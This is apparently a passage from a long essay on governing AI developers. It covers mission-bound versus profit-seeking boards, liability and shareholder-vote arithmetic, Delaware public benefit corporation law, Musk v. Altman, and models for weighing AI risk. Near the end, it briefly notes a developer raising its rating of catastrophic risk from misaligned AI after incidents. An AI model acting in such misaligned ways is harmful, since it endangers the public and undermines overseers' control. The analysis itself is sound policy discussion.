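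Two failures out of two is weak evidence. If half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, independently of one another, a sample of two would show two failures a quarter of the time. Ordinary boards have crises too, and Fried and Reiter don't provide a comparable count of those. Their sample also depends on their definition. Including companies that have missions but no investors, or missions that depend on profit, would make the record of mission-controlled business look better, but it would tell investors in OpenAI less about their own risk.

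Another problem is that the two criticisms together can explain almost any result. Critics can say a board did too little when it yields to investors and too much when it defies them and loses. A fair test would require defining a good board decision in advance. Fried and Reiter partly avoid this problem by judging directors against the directors' own aims, but a board can achieve its aims and still be wrong about what benefits the public, or miss them and do some good.

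They warn investors that unremovable guardians are risky and predict that few companies will choose to have them, but they write that they do not know whether such guardians at OpenAI are good for society. They acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity and that governments have a limited ability to regulate it. A structure that is bad for shareholders might therefore still be worth having, even if it is unpopular with founders.

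Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's failsafe because it discourages guardians from acting unreasonably, but they admit that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. The choice between the two structures depends on whether doing too much or too little would be worse. A reckless board threatens investors more than the public, but the public bears most of the harm if a board approves a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter think investors would probably leave the guardians in place in a real emergency. That assumes investors would recognise the emergency in time, but the guardians exist partly because investors may not want to see it.

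### Too much caution

A mission-bound board can also do too much by holding back products that people need. Its directors may be prone to this because they gain nothing personally from a successful release but would share the blame for a disaster. If a board held back a model that could have helped doctors find a treatment six months sooner, the patients who died in the meantime would never know that the board had failed them, and nobody would sue it or write about the delay.

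So far this worry rests on reasoning about incentives more than on evidence. Ben & Jerry's directors objected to where the company sold its ice cream, and OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive, but neither board was trying to stop a particular product. Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current guardians to hold back progress in the near future. Rivals have caught up, so a delay would do the public less good, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI's profits is another reason to expect little delay.

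Mission-bound boards may have smaller drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Losing a week on each of ten decisions may hurt a company as much as a single long argument. But some of that delay is intended, because a board can't act as a check without sometimes slowing the company down.

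### Two masters

In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is answerable to neither, because she can respond to either group's complaints by pointing to the other's interests. An AI developer's board could defend a hasty release by saying that investors needed the revenue, and a poor financial year by saying that safety came first. Either explanation might be true, but an outsider would find it hard to tell when it was an excuse.

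The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that a manager cannot maximise two things at once unless she knows how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose one plan earns $10 million more and another prevents some harm to the public. A manager told to "balance profit and safety" cannot choose between them until someone puts a value on the harm. Jensen wanted companies to use their long-run market value as the single measure of success, partly because outsiders could then see whether managers were doing their job.

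OpenAI's charter addresses part of this problem by requiring directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security. But the mission is vague. Benefiting humanity still involves weighing a treatment for some people against a danger to others, and the charter doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Anthropic's charter has no mission-only rule, so the two-masters objection applies more directly to its directors.

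In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubted that directors would protect the public just because they were allowed to. Investors choose the directors of for-profit companies and often tie their pay to the share price, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first, whatever they promise. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali defended stakeholder governance in a 2021 reply, arguing that boards can weigh several interests.

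Savitt and Kovvali's defence is more persuasive about workers, customers and lenders, who can make trouble for a company that treats them badly, than about the outsiders a mission-bound board is meant to protect. Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism applies most strongly to ordinary boards that promise to behave better, and less to Anthropic and OpenAI, where investors do not choose most of the directors.

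Profit is a clearer measure than benefit to humanity, but it leaves out externalities. Jensen recognised this problem and thought governments should set rules to deal with it. His case for a single measure therefore depends on how well the law makes companies pay for the harm they do.

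## The case for profit-seeking boards under law, liability and shareholder votes

Defenders of profit-seeking boards can accept that profit leaves out externalities, but they argue that boards should not be the ones to correct for this. In their view, companies should try to make money within limits set by governments, courts and perhaps shareholders.

### Leaving social goals to governments

The best-known version of this argument is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), by the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman argued that an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the business needs is spending somebody else's money, whether the shareholders', the customers' if prices rise, or the workers' if wages fall. He called this a tax. Elected legislatures impose ordinary taxes and are accountable to courts and voters, but the executive decides alone whom to tax and how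 to spend the money. If executives are to act as civil servants, Friedman argued, they should be chosen through a political process.

Friedman also doubted that executives would pursue social goals well. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation is trained to run a company and may have no expertise in inflation, so the effort may only cause shortages. A director who must estimate the chance that an AI model will help start a pandemic is in much the same position. Like Jensen after him, Friedman valued profit partly as a clear test of a manager's work.

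The complaint about taxation is weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic. Friedman accepted that people may found a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its managers then answer to the founders for that purpose. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares after its prospectus warned them that the mission might cost them money have little basis for calling that cost a tax. But when the people charged with protecting the mission hold back a model, they decide for millions of people who had no say in their appointment, as does a profit-seeking board that releases a model with a 1% chance of disaster. By Friedman's logic, a legislature should make that choice. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest a compromise in which the government appoints one or a few directors at AI companies, but not a majority.

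Friedman argued that people who call some problems too urgent for politics have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. His argument is good when voters have considered a rule and rejected it, but poor when a company learns of a danger long before legislators do or when the harm crosses borders. Hart and Zingales add that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. Testing a new kind of model carefully enough may be another.

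Mission-bound boards could weaken regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who are broadly sympathetic to such boards, think the boards' greatest risk may be that they give regulators a false sense of security.

### Making companies pay for harm

Even without regulation, a board that cares only about profit has some reason to care about safety. Businesses will not buy a model that leaks their data, so a developer tests for leaks even if it has no social mission. Friedman made a similar point about a large employer that improves its town because doing so attracts good workers. But a company's concern for its reputation mostly protects customers who can switch to a competitor, rather than people who have no dealings with the company.

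Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, lets people outside a company make their own claims against it. In the hypothetical release decision, releasing the model immediately carried a 1% chance of causing $400 billion in harm, and testing it first cut that chance to 0.4%. The table shows each choice's value to the company, in billions of dollars, under different rules.

| Choice | Company pays nothing | Company can lose at most 20 | Company pays all 400 | Value to society |
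|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2.0 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Test, then release | 1.5 | 1.42 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column describes a company with 20 billion in assets. Because of limited liability, its shareholders do not owe whatever the company cannot pay. A 1% chance of losing 20 billion reduces the value of releasing now by only 0.2 billion, so the board still skips the tests.

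If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would release nothing, even though testing and then releasing is worth 2.3 to society. It would bear the whole expected harm of 1.6 but receive none of the 2.4 in benefits that go to outsiders. Liability makes a company count the harm it does to others but not the benefits it cannot charge for, so a board facing full liability can be much too cautious. A government would also have to reward those benefits, for example with a subsidy, to correct this.

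The company does the right thing if a disaster would cost it between about 83 billion and 375 billion. Above the lower figure it tests the model first, and below the higher one it still releases the model afterwards. Large developers may already be inside that range. The stock market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion in November 2026. If a disaster wiped 100 billion off a company's value, through damages, lost customers or new restrictions, releasing now would be worth 1.0 to it and testing first 1.1. A very valuable company therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, which a start-up with little to lose does not have. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's good character, and it may be the best one for trusting profit-seeking boards with AI.

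Liability fails for the worst disasters, because once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, further victims cost its owners nothing. A company worth 2 trillion dollars would lose the same amount whether it caused a pandemic that did 4 trillion dollars of harm or one that did 40 trillion. After a big enough catastrophe, there might also be no working court to sue in.

Companies can also avoid paying for smaller harms. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales note that class actions are very expensive and hard to organise across legal jurisdictions, and that companies often know more than their victims about what happened. Someone hurt by a cyberattack would have to find out that a particular model had helped the attacker, and then persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a criminal's choice. If victims of the 400 billion disaster had a one in ten chance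 of winning, the expected damages would be 40 billion. The company would then compare 1.6 with 1.34 and release the model at once.

Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before any harm occurred. An insurer that covered the full 400 at cost would charge 4.0 for an immediate release and 1.6 for a tested one, and would have its own reasons to inspect the model. But it would need enough capital to pay claims, and it would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that boards struggle to estimate. The premium also would not account for the benefits to outsiders, so a fully insured developer would still choose not to release.

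### Letting shareholders vote

Shareholders could also tell a company to serve the public. Hart and Zingales want them to vote on broad policy questions, such as whether Walmart should sell high-capacity magazines, once holders of perhaps 5% of the shares back a proposal. Shareholders could still fire bad managers, which they cannot do under a self-perpetuating board.

They illustrate it with the retailer Costco, which uses antibiotics in raising chickens and so helps to breed resistant bacteria. If three people owned Costco equally, and stopping would cost the company 120 but spare the public 180 of harm, each owner would lose 40 and everyone else, including the other two owners, would gain 100 on balance (180 − 80). An owner who values a dollar gained by someone else at *λ* dollars would vote to stop if 100*λ* is more than 40, or *λ* is above 0.4. With a hundred equal owners, each would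 lose only 1.2 while others would gain 61.2, so a *λ* of about 0.02 would be enough. In a company with millions of small shareholders, almost anyone who cares about strangers at all would vote for the socially better policy.

That encouraging result rests on the assumption that a small shareholder feels responsible for the decision's whole effect on other people. In their 2017 article, Hart and Zingales assumed instead that she feels responsible only for the part of the harm proportional to her shareholding. On that assumption, she needs a *λ* above two-thirds to vote against the antibiotics, however many owners there are.

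Shareholder votes handle the release decision better. Testing costs the company 0.5 and leaves outsiders 1.8 better off, since expected harm falls by 2.4 and benefits by 0.6. A small shareholder would vote for testing if she cared about outsiders at all under the newer assumption, or if her *λ* were above 0.28 under the older one. Votes also have an advantage over lawsuits here because shareholders can count benefits to outsiders as well as harms, and could even tell a company to release a useful model at a loss.

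Shareholders could not vote on every AI release, and they would not see the confidential test results. They could more realistically vote on a standing policy, such as having outsiders examine each model before release. They would also disagree about how likely a disaster is, and Hart and Zingales concede that votes may go wrong when people dispute the facts or the values at stake. Friedman objected to shareholders campaigning for social causes because he thought they were trying to tax the other shareholders.

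Most people own shares through funds, which vote on their behalf. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could compete on how they vote. One fund might support any climate proposal that costs up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, and another might go up to $200.

Shareholder votes on AI give this case little support. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% of the vote in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. Founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so nothing they oppose can pass. But their control only partly explains the low support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a seller of company data, estimated the results without the insiders' ten-vote shares, assuming all those shares were voted against the proposals. The most popular AI proposal, for a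 report on how the company oversees its training data, would have won about 38%. A proposal to make the board's audit committee responsible for AI would have won about 12%. On the same basis, about 96% supported equal voting rights, so outside investors were willing to oppose the founders on other matters.

Low support is common for social proposals, not just those about AI. Social proposals averaged 15% support across some 3,000 large and medium-sized American companies in 2026, against 34% for proposals about corporate governance, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). The people whose savings are at stake might vote differently from their fund managers, who mostly believe they must vote for whatever raises the share price. A shareholder who wants safer AI may also decline to support a proposal for another report because they see little use in one.

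Shareholders may soon find it harder to raise such questions. Since 1942 a federal rule has governed when companies must put shareholders' proposals on the ballot. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), thought adoption likely. A&O Shearman, in *Filling The Void* (2026), expects a court challenge if the rule is abolished. The SEC had already stopped judging whether companies may leave a proposal out. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and Glass Lewis found that none reached a vote. The year before, four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote.

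### Investors who own the whole market

A shareholder may have purely selfish reasons to want a company to avoid harming others. Someone who owns a little of every listed company loses money overall when one of them makes a dollar by costing the rest two. In the release decision, this investor is better off with testing if more than about 28% of the effects on outsiders, good and bad, show up in the profits of other companies she owns. Those profits would reflect damage to power grids or banks, but not most of the suffering in a pandemic.

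James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. Institutions, which mostly hold broad portfolios, owned 75% of Meta's listed shares. McRitchie alleged that Meta's directors had raised its profits by keeping users engaged in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health and public debate, and that this hurt the economy on which those investors depend. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta and had about $67.6 billion in its stock, had good reason to prefer Meta's own success.

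The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024. Vice Chancellor Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other investments. He called externalities a serious concern but state corporate law "the wrong tool for the job", since companies that disliked Delaware's answer could incorporate in another state. Cooley counted ten companies that proposed to leave Delaware for Texas in 2026, although the worries of controlling shareholders seem to have driven the trend more than any rule about effects on outsiders.

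Laster also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warned that an investor who owns all the competitors in an industry may want them to produce less and charge more. If AI developers served such investors, they might race less, which could make AI safer, but they might also overcharge hospitals and schools. Researchers disagree about whether common ownership already raises prices. Hart and Zingales mention one study that found it raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, and another that challenged the finding.

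A company can still adopt the duty voluntarily. Laster drafted a sample charter clause that would bar a corporation from businesses that profit at the expense of the wider economy. Meta could not adopt such a clause without Zuckerberg's votes.

For everyone else, Laster pointed to regulation. The duty of loyalty helps here because it forbids directors to break the law for profit, even when the profit would exceed the fine. Suppose a statute required two months of testing and set the fine for skipping it at $10 million. The company in the example would gain half a billion dollars by breaking the law, but its directors would still have to run the tests.

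This helps only where a law exists. Laster relied on articles in which Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, argued that society should expect companies to pursue profit and regulate the damage directly. Laster acknowledged that Strine has since grown more sympathetic to reform inside companies, because companies use their power to weaken the political process that should restrain them. An AI developer that expects a safety rule to cost it billions has a strong financial reason to lobby against it.

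### How much restraint the law already allows

Directors of ordinary companies have more freedom to be careful than they often admit. Martin Shkreli, whose drug company raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold, said that Delaware law obliged him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have kept the price down on the grounds that raising it would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

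The business judgment rule makes this possible. If a shareholder sued the board in the release example for spending two months and half a billion dollars on tests, the directors could say that a disaster would bring lawsuits, hostile laws and lost customers. They would probably win even if a careful estimate had favoured an immediate release. Laster himself wrote that directors should consider effects on society when judging what will make the company valuable in the long run, since a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper.

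Directors do have to give that kind of reason. Hart and Zingales note that the rule stops protecting directors who enrich themselves or openly say that they are not maximising value. A board that announced it was giving up profit solely to benefit strangers would be taking a legal risk. The size of that risk has been less clear since *McRitchie*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) found the outcome unsurprising but raised the concern that the opinion's broad wording cast doubt on what boards may choose to do, as opposed to what they must do.

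The rule permits restraint but does not require it. It also protects a board that releases the model at once, as long as the directors informed themselves first.

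## Whether the law makes a mission-bound board weigh the public interest

The law requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to weigh the public interest. Nonprofit directors have a stricter duty, which is to serve only the organization's stated purpose. How much either duty changes a board's decisions depends on who can sue over a breach and what they would have to prove.

### Delaware's PBC statute

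OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, medical, religious and scientific effects, so a company could meet this requirement by naming support for local theatre.

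The statute sets no weights for balancing shareholders' returns, the interests of other people and the company's chosen benefit. In the hypothetical release decision, two months of testing cost the company $0.5 billion and left outsiders $1.8 billion better off. A board that valued a dollar to outsiders as highly as a dollar to shareholders would test, but one that valued it at 20 cents would count the outsiders' gain as $0.36 billion, less than the cost of testing, and release the model at once. Both boards would have balanced the interests, and the statute doesn't rule out either decision.

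Under Section 365, directors have no duty to a person merely because she would gain from the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her. The victim of a cyberattack that a model made possible could try to sue the company for the damage, but she could not sue its directors for failing to weigh her interests, because their duty is to the corporation and its stockholders. Even towards them, a director is deemed to have done her duty if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

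A director can own the company's stock and still count as "disinterested" in a balancing decision, unless that ownership would create a conflict of interest at an ordinary company. For example, an Anthropic founder with shares worth billions could vote to release a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

The statute also limits directors' liability. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, if a director without a conflict fails to balance the interests, that failure is neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors who got the balance wrong would therefore usually pay nothing, although a court might still block their decision. Founders who wanted a stricter duty could write into the charter that neglecting the public benefit counts as disloyalty.

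Section 366 requires a report at least every two years that gives the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of success in meeting the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also makes the assessment. The company has to give the report only to its stockholders, though its charter can require it to publish the report or use an outside standard. OpenAI has promised two attorneys general a public report every year, but the Grunin Center points out that the promise specifies no metrics or external benchmark.

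Section 367 sets the minimum shareholding for a suit, which is much easier to meet at a listed company. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, so the $2 million threshold for listed companies comes to about 18,000 shares, which many funds and some individuals could afford. OpenAI was still private in May 2026, when CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put its value at $852 billion. Its shareholders needed to hold 2% of the company, alone or as a group, a stake worth about $17 billion.

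### What a court could hold against a careless board

Suppose the board in the release example gives the public almost no weight and releases the model at once, despite the 1% risk of disaster. A shareholder who sued would have to argue that the directors put her profits too far ahead of the public's interests. A few shareholders might do that. An advocacy group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock in order to sue, but to sue on the company's behalf it would have to have owned shares when the board made the decision.

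The group would have the best chance of winning if it could show that the directors did not inform themselves, for example because they never asked for the test results. If the directors had read the results and discussed the risk, the group would probably lose. Releasing at once still gives society an expected gain of $1 billion, so a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it, even though testing first would have been worth more than twice as much.

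The duty therefore affects a board's procedure more than its choices. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, warns that choosing the PBC form "is not a free pass" and that directors should clearly identify the interests at stake. A board that follows this advice will at least consider the risk to outsiders, which may sometimes change a director's mind, and it will have a record to show a judge even if no one's mind changes.

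### The first ruling on PBC directors

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on how these duties apply to the sale of a company. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, the company was about to breach a promise to its lenders to hold at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, which already owned a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million on condition that they could convert the debt into shares. The conversion would raise their holding to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021.

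MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and gave other investors nine days to submit offers. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a shareholder vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), the shareholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision that requires directors selling control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He left open whether judges should still review a PBC's sale for reasonableness, which is closer scrutiny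 than they give everyday decisions. He didn't need to decide, because section 365 protected the committee and the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome that protection.

The shareholders had complained only about their own financial interests and, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), did not challenge how the committee had balanced the other interests. The judge added that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim anyway under a separate protection for deals approved by disinterested directors. Delaware strengthened that protection in 2025, and ordinary companies can also use it, so the PBC form may not have changed the result. The case also does not show what would happen to a board accused of neglecting its public benefit, since nobody made that accusation.

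### When a buyer makes an offer

The ruling matters most for takeovers. An ordinary board usually defends spending on safety by arguing that it pays in the long run. That defence fails when the board sells the company for cash, because the shareholders will have no share in its later profits.

Suppose two buyers bid for an AI developer. One offers $100 billion and plans to cut safety testing, and the other offers $90 billion and promises to keep it. Once an ordinary company's directors have decided to sell, they must generally take the $100 billion. A PBC's directors may accept either offer, and section 365 would protect them in both cases if they have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest.

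This freedom depends on the directors keeping their seats. At a PBC with no other safeguards, a disappointed bidder can ask the shareholders to elect a new board that will accept the higher price, so directors who answer to investors may be afraid to use their freedom. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust make that much harder, because they choose the directors. The PBC form helps these mission guardians in turn, because they would still have to reckon with *Revlon* if they appointed the board of an ordinary company.

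### Reports, investors and the charge of a fig leaf

Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) examined benefit corporations in states that, unlike Delaware, require a public report, and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. This suggests that many companies ignore the reporting duty when nobody enforces it, although benefit corporations were new at the time and a famous AI company would find it harder to skip a report unnoticed.

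Outsiders cannot easily check on benefit corporations. The Grunin Center could verify public data on them in only 13 jurisdictions, and some of those jurisdictions' registries do not show clearly whether a company is still active.

Investors do not seem to fear the balancing duty much. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that conventional venture capital funds were willing to back PBCs. Investors can also protect themselves by contract. MPower's two funds could appoint seven directors between them, and the company needed both funds' consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, or hire or fire managers. These rights gave the funds little reason to worry about how the board would balance competing interests. But MPower was desperate for cash, and an AI developer with many willing investors could refuse such terms.

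All this supports critics who regard PBC status as a public-spirited label on a company that behaves like any other. The Grunin Center compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded in early 2026, when the Pentagon sought contracts that would give it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused, wanting stronger protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed with an extra restriction and argued that a good future requires AI developers to work closely with governments. The Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form did not act as a constraint in this case.

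That is right, but the PBC form may still have been useful to Anthropic. Refusing a government customer can be expensive, and a PBC's directors can defend the cost by citing the public interest, without arguing that the refusal will pay off financially. An ordinary company could probably have refused too, by citing its reputation with customers and staff. The PBC form matters most when directors want to benefit the public in a way they cannot plausibly describe as profitable, and such cases may be rare unless the company is being sold.

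Critics who call PBC status a fig leaf are therefore right that it doesn't prove a company will serve the public. But their criticism is less fair to the statute, which gives directors who already care about outsiders a better legal defence.

### The duty to a charity's purpose

Nonprofit law goes further, because a charity's directors may not trade its purpose against anyone's profit. They still have wide discretion over how to pursue that purpose. The directors of a charity for safe AI could reasonably disagree about whether to release a particular model, but they could not approve a release simply because it would enrich investors.

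Section 363 of the Delaware Code also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, so a PBC cannot absorb a charity through a merger. OpenAI kept its nonprofit and turned the for-profit arm beneath it into a PBC.

In California, where OpenAI is based, only the attorney general could sue over a charity's purpose until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a special interest, such as a charity's own trustees. The court saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one official, but it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by members of the public.

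Donors later gained more power to sue. In 2005 a California court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The foundation had paid for the post on certain conditions, and complained that the university took the money without appointing anyone qualified. A donor can enforce a gift as a trust only if it was made for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes.

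These rules determined how far Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, could take his lawsuit against it. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, mostly through funds that legally owned the money before passing it on. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk therefore had no right to sue and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can enforce a charitable trust even after giving through an intermediary. She left the question of whether a trust existed for trial, because the parties disputed whether Musk had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

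Her reading of California law helps large donors who attached specific conditions to their gifts, but not the users and bystanders whom a mission to benefit humanity is supposed to protect.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed the suit in August 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and, later, Microsoft. He accused them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quoted her view that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up".

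Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported. Three claims remained:

- breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation
- unjust enrichment, meaning that they and OpenAI Group PBC had kept gains that were not rightfully theirs
- aiding and abetting the breach of trust, against Microsoft

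In April 2026, Musk asked the court to return the gains to the charity instead of paying him, to remove Altman from the charity's board and to undo the conversion to a PBC, according to the Grunin Center.

There was serious evidence on both sides. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him". In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into a new for-profit arm. But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would provide cash. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which CBS News reported had created value for the nonprofit. Their testimony is a better defense against the complaint that someone looted the charity than against the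 complaint that the charity abandoned its purpose, since a charity can grow rich while doing something other than what its donors gave money for.

The jury did not decide any of this, because on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. On the verdict form, jurors first had to answer whether the time limit barred the claim for breach of trust, and later whether it barred the claim for unjust enrichment. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that answering "yes" to both meant skipping every other question, including whether anyone had breached a trust and whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

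The cut-off dates for Musk's claims were August 2021 for breach of trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018, and Musk had publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" in September 2020.

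The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted its finding the same day, and Bloomberg Tax's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI's Overhaul* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She formally adopted the finding two days later. Musk promised to appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so he could do so immediately. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on the court's docket, reports that by mid-August the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator for the whole dispute, while the parties were still arguing over Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

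OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or what such a trust would have required.

The time limit on suing is a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a charity's mission. If a charity changes gradually, a donor may have little to complain about until years later, and by then the donor has known about the early steps for too long to sue over them. Few donors would pay for a lawsuit like this one. The one who did owned a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to question his motives.

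Attorneys general do not have to prove a special interest, and they can act before a restructuring takes effect, as two of them did at OpenAI. The Grunin Center thinks OpenAI received attention partly because it is large and famous, and that a smaller company could drift from its mission without anyone intervening. The center also expects attorneys general to become central to governing AI companies that are PBCs. That is plausible for OpenAI because a charity controls it. Anthropic has no charity above it, so its balancing duty depends mainly on its shareholders and trustees.

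## Whether a board can measure the social benefits and costs of AI

Directors who want to serve the public, and have legal protection when they do, still have to work out which decision would serve it. This is hard because nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are, a model's benefits and harms often fall on different people, and people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

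Experience tells a board little about the risk of rare disasters. In the invented release decision, testing was worth the delay if the chance of disaster was above about 0.46%. A board would need about 650 similar releases in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the risk was lower than that. Developers release only a handful of major models a year, and each can do things earlier models could not.

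They therefore rely on tests and judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was little risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Claude had scored too highly on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

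The conclusions usually come in words rather than numbers, so a director cannot use them to calculate the expected harm. For example, in the safety document for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

In advanced biology, the gains and losses from restricting an AI model can fall on different people. If a developer stops its model from answering questions that might help someone design a new weapon, it protects the people such a weapon would kill but slows research that would help patients. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk of such misuse very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society.

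### Adding up expected values

The textbook way to decide is to multiply each benefit and harm by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Jones (2023) applied this method to AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly risk *δ* of human extinction. If society uses the AI for *T* years, consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability exp(−*δT*). Society chooses *T* to make this as large as possible:

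exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*))

Here *u*(*c*) is a person's wellbeing at consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero. One more year of AI adds *g* to consumption but carries a probability *δ* of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones uses *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u′*(*c*)*c*), which is the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Society should continue while *δv*(*c*) is less than *g*, and stop when

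*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio of the two, *v*, is roughly 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is 10. Society should then use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

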